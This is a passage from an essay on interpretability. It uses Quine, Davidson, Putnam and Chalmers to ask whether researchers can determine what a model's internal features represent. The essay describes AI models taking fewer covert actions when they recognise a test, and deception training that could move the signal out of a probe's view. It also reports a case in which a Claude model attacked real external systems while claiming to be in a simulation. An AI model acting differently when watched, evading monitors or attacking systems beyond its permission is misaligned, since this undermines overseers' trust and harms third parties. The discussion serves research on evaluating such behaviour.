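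Pierucci and colleagues treat models' awareness of evaluations as a measurement problem. A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, but they cite work by Schoen and others in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated. Removing this reasoning could increase covert actions. So a model may look safer partly because it has recognised the test.

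Training on a measurement causes a different problem. Suppose developers find a direction that tracks deception and penalise the model whenever its score on that direction is high. The score will fall if the model becomes less deceptive, but it will also fall if the model comes to carry the same information in another direction, which the probe doesn't measure.

These problems have partial remedies. Reading an activation doesn't alter the text or the weights, so the model has nothing to respond to unless the scenario itself looks like a test. Developers can keep a copy of the model from before the training, fit a new probe to the changed model, and reserve some measurements that are never used for training. Biologists also work with subjects that react, so they hide their loudspeakers. But a vervet that has grown used to a recording is still much the same animal, whereas further training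 can change the representation the researcher was trying to read.

### Is there one correct reading?

Quine would doubt that even a perfect experiment could settle what a word refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his best-known example. A rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". A translator writes "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit just as well, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts.

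The translator might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would favour "whole rabbit" over "rabbit part" only if the translator has understood the phrase translated as "is the same as". That phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then "yes" fits "rabbit part" too. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything a speaker would ever say or do, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. In his words, there are "better and worse manuals rather than flatly right and wrong ones".

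Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in physics either, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables. Quine answered that even after someone had settled on a theory of the whole physical world, the choice between translations would still be open.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares Quine's translator with engineers who want to know what a black-box model is referring to. The comparison fits people who study only a model's answers, because Quine allowed his translator only behavioural evidence. Interpretability researchers can also examine the inside of the network, which lets them rule out many readings in practice. For example, suppose a feature supplies the number when a model counts rabbits, and it gives 1 for one rabbit. "Rabbit" is then a far simpler label for the feature than "rabbit part". But Quine could reinterpret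 the counting features as well, so internal access alone doesn't refute him.

Donald Davidson accepted much of this but found it less alarming. In his example, which works like Hilary Putnam's cat and mat, "Rome" could refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome if "is a city in Italy" were true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Davidson compared the two schemes to Fahrenheit and Celsius. An object's temperature is real even though it is 77 degrees on one scale and 25 on the other. An interpreter only has to choose a scheme and keep to it.

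Interpretability researchers can sort their disagreements by whether the rival labels lead to different predictions. If two sets of labels are like two temperature scales, a rule converts one into the other and both lead to the same predictions about every text and every edit, so choosing between them is a matter of convenience. In the invented audit, the rival labels "apologies" and "declining a request" led to different predictions, so at least one had to be wrong.

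Davidson's method also depends on what he called charity, which means interpreting people so that their behaviour makes as much sense as possible. If somebody calls emeralds blue, she may use "blue" to mean green, or she may mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either reading, as long as the rest of the interpretation fitted.

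Chalmers is more hopeful about finding definite answers. A complete theory of what makes a state represent something, together with complete knowledge of a network and its surroundings, ought to determine what the network represents. Nobody has such a theory. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open, so many philosophers now combine the two. The surroundings matter because two internally identical systems could refer to different things. In another of Putnam's thought experiments, people on a distant planet use "water" for a liquid that looks like ours but is chemically different. If Putnam is right, a researcher with only the weights and activations could not always tell what a feature refers to.

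Chalmers also sets aside the question of whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70 without believing or wanting anything in the human sense. Researchers can attribute goals and models of the world to an AI system in this weaker sense and ask separately whether it has beliefs. He suspects that "belief" covers several notions, so some disputes about what a system *really* believes are partly about what the word means.

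Pierucci and colleagues discuss a case from a 2026 Anthropic investigation. Claude models had test instructions stating that they were in a simulated network with no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach other organisations' real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked such systems and repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't reliably stop the attacks, which weakens the charitable reading that the model believed it was attacking a practice target. Anthropic withdrew its earlier interpretation and warned against inferring what Claude "believed" from its written reasoning alone. What the model wrote, what its activations tracked and what would have changed its behaviour are separate findings, and there may be no single belief that fits all three.
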